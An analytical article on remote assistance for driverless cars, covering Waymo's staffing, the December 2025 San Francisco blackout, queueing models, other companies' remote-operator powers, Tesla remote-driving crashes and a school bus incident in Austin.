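The disagreement over autonomy also leaves out waiting times, which matter most for a shared pool of staff. Cars that rarely request help can still wait a long time for it if the company has cut staff to match, and frequent requests are harmless if agents answer promptly. Waiting times in the busiest hour, especially the longest ones, would show whether help arrives when cars need it. They would also reveal much less about the software than the request rate does.

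### From 3,000 vehicles to 20,000

Waymo's fleet has grown since February, but no newer count of its agents seems to have appeared. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported on 19 October that Waymo had 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, paid for partly with $5 billion of new debt. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, adds an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 and puts paid rides at upwards of half a million a week. (Stumpf also writes that Waymo needs people to steer its cars remotely, which contradicts Waymo's account of what its agents do.)

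If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty in October, there would be 57 vehicles per agent and at most 85 seconds of agent time per ride, down from 106. Waymo may have hired more agents since. At February's ratio of vehicles to agents, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 467 agents on duty. To support that fleet with 70 agents who are no busier than before, Waymo would have to cut the agent time each vehicle needs by 85%.

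The likely number is somewhere in between and depends partly on what the spare agents are for. Suppose Waymo's 70 agents were busy 60% of the time in February, which is a guess. If the other 40% was kept free to handle random clusters of requests, then by the square-root rule 20,000 vehicles would need about 350 agents for similar service, a quarter fewer than 467. If Waymo keeps that spare time for evening peaks and for events that stop many cars at once, the reduction mostly disappears, because five times as many cars in a city would send about five times as many requests when its streets close. Spreading the fleet over more cities would help. Herger counted 13 metropolitan areas with a commercial Waymo service in September, compared with the six cities in Waymo's February letter.

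## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo's cars began to request help faster than its agents could answer. Many cars waited in traffic lanes or in the middle of intersections. One Mission District resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars crowded the intersection outside his flat, and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up.

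The best evidence about that day comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later Waymo (2026) volunteered both in a written response to the CPUC. The city answered in February with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on transport, fire and emergency dispatch records.

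### From noon to midnight

Some traffic signals had failed by noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a request for an agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits at the intersection for a reply. Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling some cars back to the depot, but only because its own buildings had lost power.

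At about 5 p.m. the confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. At 5:55 Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them in. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out. The filing does not explain why the surge came at 5 p.m. rather than at noon. It may have come then because the sun was setting and Saturday evenings are busy, but this is a guess.

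The city recorded problems from as early as 2:20 p.m., when the first fire engine to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to spend time moving it so that other engines could get in. At 5:14 an ambulance set out for an address near 7th Street and came across a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff phoned Waymo at 5:28 to have the car moved and again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 the city sent firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue and messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area. It messaged them again five minutes later, but a Waymo car still blocked one of the units.

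Waymo runs a hotline for first responders. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., city dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, according to SFMTA. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the other 30 averaged under three and a half minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself. In a similar incident in June 2025, five calls took 38 minutes, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

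The blackout backed up both the remote assistance queue for cars and the hotline, which is a queue for people. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA) in its account of a later city hearing, Waymo blamed the surge in remote assistance requests for the slow hotline answers as well, which suggests that the two queues share some staff. The city's own responders were also short of time, because 911 calls were about 40% above average that day and calls to the fire department were 58% above average.

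The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stationary Waymo car blocked public transport, and one of those delays lasted 41 minutes. The city thinks the true numbers are much higher, because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Suspension stops new trips but leaves the cars on the street, and empty cars returning to the depot may still have to cross intersections with dark signals. Some reports may also have come late because people are more likely to complain about a car that has been in the way for a while.

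### 1,593 stoppages by at most 829 cars

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", or about two per car. The CPUC defines these as stops of 120 seconds or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Some accounts mistake the number of stoppages for the number of cars, though at most 829 cars were involved. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA reports that over 1,500 stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes.

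The figure is an imperfect measure of how much the cars obstructed traffic. Waymo points out that it includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour. But it excludes stops of less than two minutes and counts a two-hour stop the same as a two-minute one. It shows only that the stops totalled at least 53 car-hours (1,593 × 2 minutes). Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted, and the city cannot find out because Waymo's data reports to the CPUC are confidential.

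More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. In most other cases, someone had to retrieve it in person. Waymo told KQED that it knew of 62 manual retrievals by its roadside crews or tow trucks, while SFCTA counts at least 63. Some of the 62 cars had already parked out of the way. Waymo also knows of two cars that first responders moved, but the city has records of at least four such incidents.

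The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's blog post three days later, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. So they could usually handle a dark signal, although Waymo doesn't say how often an agent confirmed the crossing first.

The 7,000 crossings make the backlog a little puzzling. If every crossing had needed a confirmation that took an agent 20 seconds, the day's total would have been 39 agent-hours. Even if all the requests had arrived within one hour, they would have occupied 39 agents, and Waymo had about 70 on duty in February. Most agents may have been busy with other cities, the requests may have taken far longer than usual to answer, cars may have asked several times at the same junction, or only some agents may have been certified to answer. Waymo has not published enough information to explain the backlog.

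### How the backlog grows

Erlang's formula assumes that cars request help independently of one another. On 20 December, the blackout gave hundreds of cars the same reason to request help in the same few hours.

In the invented fleet of a thousand cars, requests normally keep 20 of the 25 agents busy, and chance typically changes that number by about 4.5. Suppose a blackout triples the requests, from 20 a minute to 60. Handling them would take 60 agents, 40 more than average, and that increase is about nine times the usual variation. Independent requests would practically never produce such a surge, so a team sized for them would be much too small.

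The 25 agents take a minute over each request, so together they clear 25 a minute. With 60 arriving each minute, the queue at first grows by 35 a minute. The growth then slows, because a car waiting for an answer stays where it is and meets no new dark signals, so fewer cars are left to send requests. If it didn't slow, the queue would hold 1,050 cars after half an hour, more than there are on the road.

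Let s be the number of cars that are waiting or with an agent. Each of the other 1,000 − s cars sends 3.6 requests an hour, or 0.06 a minute, so that

growth of s per minute = 0.06 × (1,000 − s) − 25

The growth stops when 417 cars are still driving and 583 are not. If the count starts from zero, the number after t minutes is roughly

s = 583 × (1 − e^(−0.06t))

That gives 150 stopped cars after five minutes, 260 after ten, 490 after half an hour and 570 after an hour. The queue levels off only because more than half the fleet has stopped. A car that requests help at that point waits about 22 minutes, compared with an average of 2.5 seconds on a normal day.

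A real queue might be shorter, since some cars resolve their own requests while they wait, or longer, because stopped cars get in each other's way. Smith noticed in pictures from that Saturday that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Suppose a robotaxi is waiting at a dark signal and the traffic behind it reaches back into the previous junction, where a second robotaxi is stuck. If an agent handles the second car's request first, they spend a minute telling it to go when it can't move, and it may soon send another request. Smith says that clearing such a jam may require agents to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

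### What went wrong

Waymo says its cars requested confirmation from remote staff too readily. It wrote the confirmation rule "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment and kept it as the fleet grew. The company says the rule worked in smaller outages but needed refining to match the current scale.

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble. The times in the filings support his view, since dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 p.m., the requests surged at about 5, and Waymo acted at 5:55.

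Waymo gave two reasons for the delay, both reported by The Voice of San Francisco. It said the utility's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, which is a fair excuse for the first hour or two. It also said its protocol is to get riders to their destinations, so it did not want to cancel trips in progress. This second reason doesn't explain much of the delay, because a company can refuse new bookings and still let current passengers finish their trips, and most of the active trips on 20 December did finish.

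Smith objects that the cars waited in live traffic lanes. Before Waymo explained what had happened, he speculated that the cars might have lost their wireless connection, that they might have rejected everything the agents suggested, or that the system for sorting and assigning requests might have handled the overload badly. Waymo's account of a backlog best fits the third explanation, though some cars may also have rejected advice.

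These explanations are compatible, but they imply different things about the next emergency. A better rule for dark signals solves the problem if the confirmation rule was the real cause. But if Koopman or Smith is right, any other event that confuses many cars at once will block streets again, however well the cars handle traffic signals.

### Comparing the remedies

A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo on 2 March 2026. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response programme, took "full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening". Waymo had by then added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. It had also given staff a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, told the hearing that cars at dark lights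 then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

The same equation gives a rough comparison of what each kind of response would do for the invented fleet.

| Response to the tripled requests | Cars waiting or with an agent once the queue levels off | Wait for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| None (1,000 cars, 25 agents) | 583 | 22 minutes |
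| Double the agents to 50 | 167 | 2.3 minutes |
| Take half the cars off the road | 83 | 2.3 minutes |
| Tell cars not to ask about dark signals | about 20 | 2.5 seconds |

#### More agents

Doubling the staff helps a lot but is not enough. By the square-root rule, the company would need about 69 agents to keep its usual quality of service, 44 more than on a normal day. The extra agents would also have to start quickly, since 150 cars stop in the first five minutes. Confirming that a car may cross a dark junction is presumably one of the easier tasks, so a company could certify other employees to do it in an emergency. Rider support staff are an obvious choice, though they would also be taking calls from passengers in stopped cars.

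Jain told the supervisors that Waymo analyses demand and can increase the supply of remote assistance accordingly. Cooper said that staffing for major incidents had improved but could not say how many people the company had added. According to SFCTA, Waymo also declined to say when its capacity would increase. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood compared the city's time on hold with the 30 seconds that a state law would allow from July. He wanted a workforce that could become much larger in an emergency, but without staffing numbers there is no way to judge whether Waymo has one.

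Waymo is also setting up a form of triage for operational problems, which could help with cars that block each other. Another idea raised at the hearing was to have companies such as DoorDash send people to stalled cars, which would help when no remote agent can free them.

#### An instruction to the whole fleet

Telling the cars not to ask gives the best result in the table because it prevents the extra requests. It works immediately only if it also releases cars that are already waiting. If they still had to wait for an agent, the invented company would need about 50 minutes to clear the 490 cars that stopped in the first half hour, even with new requests back to normal.

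This remedy carries a safety risk, because the confirmation was there to stop a car from driving into an intersection when it shouldn't. Without it, the car relies on its own software. A mistaken instruction could also affect every car in the region, rather than the single car affected by an agent's mistake. The instruction also has to reach the cars, and it works only for a problem that engineers have anticipated, so an instruction for dark signals may not help on a flooded street.

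#### Earlier suspension

Taking cars off the road shortens the wait whatever the cause, even before the company understands it. In the invented fleet, halving the number of cars shortens the wait as much as doubling the agents. But a car in the queue cannot drive to a depot until someone answers it, and on 20 December some of Waymo's depots had no power. The company therefore has to act early, when the evidence is weak, and will sometimes cancel rides for an outage that ends in ten minutes. Waymo's new alert could be most useful for making this early decision. About 560 of the invented cars would have stopped in the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension.

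Waymo's listed changes do not include a new rule about where a car should wait, which was Smith's concern. Having cars pull over after waiting, say, a minute for an answer would limit the disruption from any backlog. This would work better before a jam forms, since a gridlocked street may have no free kerb.

SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to make companies test them with the city in tabletop exercises and, if the city asks, on the road. Smith notes that an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation had recommended "break-the-glass plans for emergencies" in late 2024, a year before the blackout. At the March hearing, the fire and emergency departments also asked Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" messages directly to its software, so nobody would have to wait on the hotline. Cooper would not commit to that at the hearing.

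### What the regulators have found

No regulator appears to have published findings on why the robotaxis stopped during the blackout. The state regulates robotaxis, and San Francisco has no power to do so. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the current rulemaking needed to address, while the city asked the commission to deal with disaster planning early.

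So far the commission's drafting has favored Waymo on this. Commissioner Matthew Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, contains nine findings of fact on matters such as permit exemptions, airports and new types of vehicle, but none about the blackout. The proposal keeps the proceeding open, so the commission could still return to the subject.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles temporarily barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, but for reasons other than the blackout. According to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), the reasons included three cars that entered an active construction zone and one that tried to pass police vehicles setting up a roadblock.

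### July and November 2026

Large numbers of Waymo's cars have stopped in San Francisco at least twice since the blackout, and dark traffic signals were not the main problem either time.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic in the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The bridge was closed, and crowds were leaving a fireworks display there. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Many people in the area also reported losing mobile phone service. If the cars lost service too, extra agents would have made no difference, and a message to the fleet might not have arrived. Koopman told the station that even with working communications, a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once.

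Some of the cars ran out of power and needed towing. The queueing model leaves this out by assuming that a waiting car will drive off as soon as it gets an answer. After a long enough wait, an agent can no longer help and the company has to send a truck.

Heavy rain flooded parts of the city on 18 November. At about 10:20 a.m. a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Several others apparently stalled on the same street. A passenger elsewhere had been in a car for an hour and a half. It had pulled over about ten times, and he could no longer reach support. He thought this was probably because too many people were calling. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) confirms that Waymo suspended the service that day.

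The flood was a partial test of running fewer cars. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* puts the suspension at around 11 a.m. and reports that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance. The smaller fleet still blocked a street. Fewer cars probably stalled than would have otherwise, but no count has appeared to compare with the 1,593 stoppages in December. The passenger's trip also shows the effect of Smith's remedy, since pulling over ten times is miserable for the person in the car but disrupts other traffic much less than stopping in one of the few passable lanes.

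Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of a forecast storm and unusually high tides, while the city was asking people to avoid unnecessary travel. ABC News reported that the mayor welcomed the decision. Pausing service is the most reliable of the remedies, because a car in a depot can't block an ambulance, but it requires a forecast. Koopman had asked in December what would have happened in an earthquake. If one struck, the cars would already be on the streets, many with passengers, when the first requests came in.

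## What remote staff may do at other US companies, and the Austin school bus incident

Waymo's agents advise its cars, and the company says they have never driven one on a public road. Other US companies give their remote staff different powers, which affect how long a request occupies an operator and how much harm an operator's mistake can do.

Most of the public evidence comes from Senator Markey's inquiry. On 3 February 2026 he sent 14 questions to Waymo, the truck company Aurora, and five companies that run or develop driverless passenger vehicles: May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and Zoox. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines became public at a Senate hearing the next day. All seven companies had replied by 26 March.

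### The six replies compared

The table combines the companies' letters with later answers that Senator Markey's office published. Latency here means the one-way signal delay in milliseconds (ms).

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they sit | Latency | Shift | If nobody answers or the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not given | 12 hours | Truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
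| May Mobility | Approve choices the vehicle proposes, or suggest one | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms | 7¾ hours | Not stated |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest a path, direct the car to move or stop | Las Vegas | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | Not stated | Car moves to or stays in a safe position; field staff may go to it |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | United States | 200 ms | Not stated | Car comes to a safe state |
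| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, and drive it at up to 10 mph | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given | About 7½ hours at the desk | Not stated |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Several US centres | Worst case 333 ms | Not stated | Car can pull over by itself |

The latency column is of limited use because most of the companies that answered gave only the time a signal spends on the network, which leaves out time spent waiting in the queue. The senator had asked how long a human takes to begin dealing with a vehicle's request, and how long the vehicle takes to carry out the human's action. No company gave its longest wait. Motional evaluates its agents partly on how long they take to connect and resolve a request, so it must have such figures.

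Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. A car at 10 mph travels 1.3 metres in 300 ms, before the operator can begin to react. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that lets its staff drive remotely, gave no latency figure. May Mobility's worst-case latency of 500 ms is high compared with the others', but its agents have no access to the steering or brakes.

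### How these powers change the staffing

May Mobility's agents mostly review plans made by the vehicle's software. The vehicle proposes a choice that may take it outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, and the agent approves it or suggests another. This probably keeps requests short, but each approval lets the vehicle make an exception to its normal rules, so a careless one could have serious consequences.

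May Mobility also gives its agents unusually generous breaks: ten minutes for every 75 worked, plus half an hour for lunch. These add up to 80 minutes of the eight and a quarter hours between arriving and leaving, or about a sixth of the day. A company with this schedule that wanted 25 agents at their desks would need 30 on the shift. May Mobility's shifts run only between 7:45 a.m. and 6 p.m., so it needs no agents at night. Aurora runs trucks around the clock with 12-hour shifts. Neither company has published error rates, so we can't tell whether the shorter shifts and frequent breaks produce better answers.

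#### Motional's obstacles

In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions were about getting around unusual static obstacles. The figure is now about 6%, because the cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. Motional also turns the paths its agents have reviewed into training data, so helping one car may mean that later cars don't need the same help.

These figures are shares of total requests, and Motional did not disclose the total. If all its other requests had stayed at the same rate per mile, every 100 requests in 2022 would have fallen to about 11 over the same distance. The fall would be smaller if the cars moved into harder areas and needed help for new reasons. Either way, the agents' work has changed almost completely in four years. A company that planned its staffing from 2022 handling times would be using figures for a kind of request that has nearly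 disappeared.

#### Fewer cars when staff are busy

Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are across all its centres in real time. When they are stretched, it can call in more staff or move sessions to another centre. It can also make fewer robotaxis available, in which case the number of staff limits the number of cars.

This gives Zoox a reason to employ enough people, because it loses fares when it has too few. At a company that keeps every car running, much of the harm from understaffing falls on drivers stuck behind a waiting robotaxi. But Zoox has not said how busy its staff must be before it acts. The measure also works best when demand on staff rises gradually. In the invented fleet of a thousand cars, a blackout stopped 150 in the first five minutes, which leaves little time to withdraw cars that are already out.

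#### Tesla's last resort

Tesla gives its operators the widest powers. They can advise a car, change its path or destination, reboot its systems and nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. If all that fails, they can drive it. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says remote driving is rare and lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or an employee to arrive.

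Remote driving could save considerable labour. Suppose that 1% of the invented fleet's 1,200 hourly requests, or 12 an hour, involve a car that remote advice cannot get moving. If the company allows remote driving and each car takes five minutes, it needs one extra person at work. If it forbids remote driving and a field worker needs 45 minutes to reach and move each car, it needs nine, and the cars block the road for longer.

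### Why no company says how often its staff help

Like Waymo, the other six companies declined to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles. Tesla cited trade secrets. May Mobility argued that the figure changes constantly as the technology improves and that companies don't measure it in a standard way. Nuro wrote that disclosing the requested details could create security weaknesses, compromise privacy or reveal proprietary information. Aurora said only that the frequency varies and that it considers operational details commercially sensitive. Motional and Zoox gave no specific reason.

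May Mobility has a point that different companies' figures may not be comparable. Cruise, for example, counted sessions that its cars resolved before a human looked at them, and another company might not. But that is a better reason to agree on a definition than to publish nothing. It's also hard to see how an average number of requests per mile would help someone attack a vehicle.

The senator also asked for every crash or near-miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had none. Zoox and May Mobility pointed to the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Waymo called the information confidential. Five weeks earlier, one of its agents had given a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin. Tesla answered the first and third groups of questions but not this one. By then,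 Tesla operators had crashed at least two cars while driving them remotely.

### Tesla cars that crashed under remote control

Those two crashes were not yet public. Tesla had asked NHTSA to redact the descriptions in its crash reports, and did not drop the redactions until May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes both crashes and a third. In October, *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) added two more crashes, both from August.

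| When and where | The situation | What the operator hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Car would not move forward | Metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Monitor in the car asked for help with navigation | Construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Car needed help leaving a dead-end road | Tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
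| August 2026, Dallas | Car stuck between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | Car in an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | 1 mph |

The last three crashes damaged only property. In the first two, a safety monitor was in the car and there were no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. All five crashes happened at speeds below Tesla's 10 mph limit, which made them milder but did not prevent them.

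Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but a takeover that ends well doesn't produce a crash report. Tesla does not publish how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share go wrong.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from the newsletter Motorhead (2026), counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data from July 2025 to September 2026, so remote drivers were at the controls in 12% of them. If Tesla is right that takeovers are rare and short, remote drivers must have driven far less than 12% of the miles. Remote driving is therefore probably much more likely per mile to end in a scrape than the software's driving. But remote drivers take over where scrapes are likely, such as in a gap between a concrete mixer and an SUV, and a driver in the car might have scraped something there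 too.

Motorhead also found no description of a remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021, as one would expect from companies that don't drive their cars remotely. This doesn't show whether bad advice from remote staff contributed to any crashes, because a car that follows advice is still driving itself.

#### Monitors in the car

Tesla started its service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars in Austin, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025). Counting the remote operators, the service used more than one person per car, so it saved no labour. Each remote operator had a colleague in the car, but in July 2025 and January 2026 a remote operator crashed the car after the observer asked for help.

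Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, and its cars had driven nearly two million miles without them by the end of September, according to Motorhead. Operators should have been easy to spare in the summer, when the fleet was still small. Electrek cites a count of about 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston. In October NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimated the number of 2026-model Tesla robotaxis at 1,000, though some may not be in service. A last resort that occupies one operator completely is much harder to offer to 1,000 cars than to 26.

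### The promise that cars will reject bad advice

Companies that rule out remote driving rely on the car to catch their staff's mistakes. Zoox wrote that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the agent was looking at an old picture. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Waymo gave similar assurances. Tesla's letter is less explicit and describes limits on its operators' commands, such as checks on speed and connection quality.

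For a suggested path, the promise is believable, because the car's sensors can test whether the space is free.

Questions of fact are different because a car requests human help when its own software can't decide what something is, so it has no better source to check the answer against. The software could still reject the answer if its own evidence were strong enough, but with such evidence it would hardly have needed help.

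### East Oltorf Street, 12 January 2026

The best documented failure of this kind involved a Waymo car and a school bus. In March, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety changes, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 on a clear Monday morning, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to stop on this undivided street. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

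The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another vehicle passed on its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hit.

The software's first decision was right. If nobody had answered, the car would presumably have stayed where it was until the bus retracted its arms, and the delay would have done little harm. A faster answer would not have helped, because the answer itself led the car to pass the children illegally. On the night of the San Francisco blackout, by contrast, cars blocked the road because answers came too slowly.

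The NTSB has not explained why the agent said no. Four vehicles had already passed the bus, which may have made it look as though traffic was free to go, but this is a guess. The investigation is still open. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety researcher Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began in January.

#### Licences and latency

Senator Markey's office cites this case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances, and the case does show that a Waymo car followed an unsafe answer. The office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether high latency had given the agent outdated information, but the NTSB's account so far doesn't support either explanation.

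The agent was in Michigan. Waymo's practice of accepting foreign licences, which the senator criticises, concerns its agents in the Philippines. The NTSB has not said what licence this agent held, but the incident is no evidence that overseas staff make more mistakes. (Motional has a few agents without any licence, because a physical disability prevents them from getting one.)

The bus already had its stop arms out when the car stopped, and they were still out when the car passed, so a picture that was 150 ms old, or even several seconds old, would have shown them. A blurred or badly framed picture could explain the mistake better than latency, and so could an agent who was tired, hurried or confused by the question.

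#### School bus violations with a different cause

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before this, usually because of a software fault. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an update released on 20 August 2025. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the cars predicted what others would do, and some that had stopped for a school bus incorrectly registered that they were blocking it and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It finished installing a fix on 17 November.

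Austin's school district counted 19 violations that autumn. One car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times, and NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked the company whether it would in her email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). Stopping at those times would have removed the risk whether the cause was faulty software or bad advice from remote staff.

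Violations continued after the fix. The agent's wrong answer came two months later, and the NTSB is also investigating incidents on 14 January and 25 March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports the March incident. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. There is no public count of how many later incidents followed an agent's answer, so these incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents are wrong.

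Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer is confident the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. On East Oltorf Street, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus, then moved because a person wrongly told it the bus's signals were off. Five other drivers made the same mistake there, but they decided for themselves.

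### What it costs to catch an agent's mistake

Sharing agents among many cars shortens waits but doesn't reduce mistakes, which grow in proportion to the number of answers. If agents got one answer in a thousand wrong, the hypothetical fleet's 1,200 requests an hour would produce about 29 wrong answers a day, assuming steady demand. Doubling the number of agents would nearly eliminate waits, but there would still be about 29 wrong answers a day. Most would be harmless, such as misjudging whether a cabin is clean, but some would concern children getting on a school bus.

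If agents spent ten seconds longer on each one-minute request, the offered load would rise from 20 to 23.3, and the company would need about 29 agents instead of 25 to keep waits similar. The extra time might prevent mistakes caused by rushing, but it can't give an agent a better camera angle.

#### A second agent

Another option is to ask two people. The benefit depends on how unsure the car is and how often agents are wrong. Suppose a car thinks there is a 70% chance that a bus's signals are active, and an agent gives the wrong answer one time in a hundred. After one "No", the chance that the signals are active after all is

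(0.7 × 0.01) ÷ (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 2.3%

or about 1 in 43. That may be acceptable for a question about a parked van, but it is far too high for a school bus. If a second agent also says "No", and the two make mistakes independently, the chance drops to about 1 in 4,200:

(0.7 × 0.01²) ÷ (0.7 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.99²) ≈ 0.024%

The real improvement would be smaller, because both agents see the same pictures and might misread them in the same way. The second agent should at least not see the first one's answer. The car would also wait needlessly more often, because when the signals are off, there is a 2% chance that at least one agent says they are on.

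Checking every answer in this way would double the load to 40 and require about 47 agents, nearly twice as many as before. Checking only the riskiest 5% of requests would raise the load to 21 and require one extra agent. The software can easily recognise some of those requests, such as one about a school bus, because the request already identifies the danger. The company can afford double-checking if it limits it to such requests.

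Providing a second opinion is harder during a surge. A company with a long queue will be tempted to drop it just when agents are hurried and most likely to need one. Some agents may also be handling emergencies, and they should not have to check someone else's answers at the same time. After a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to a separate NTSB account. The child had minor injuries.

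#### Checking afterwards

The companies mostly review answers later. Tesla audits a random selection of help requests and takes operators off duty for coaching if it finds a gap in their knowledge. May Mobility searches its records for sessions that an agent could have handled better, turns them into training simulations, and dismisses agents who don't improve. These reviews don't slow the queue, because staff can do them at quiet times.

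Reviewing a sample of requests takes little staff time but finds few individual mistakes. If the invented company reviewed 2% of its requests and spent a minute on each, the work would take less than half of one person's time. It would find one wrong answer about every 42 hours and miss about 50 others in that time. That is enough to notice an agent who is often wrong or a question that many agents misunderstand, but it would not have kept the car on East Oltorf Street from moving.

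A company could also take the decision away from remote agents, at least for school buses. The car would stay stopped until its own sensors showed the bus's lights off and its arms retracted, even if an agent instructed it to proceed. This would require no extra agents on an ordinary morning. But if the software mistook a parked bus for an active one, no agent could release the car remotely, and it would block the lane until the bus left or a field worker arrived.

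## Legal rules on staffing ratios and response times

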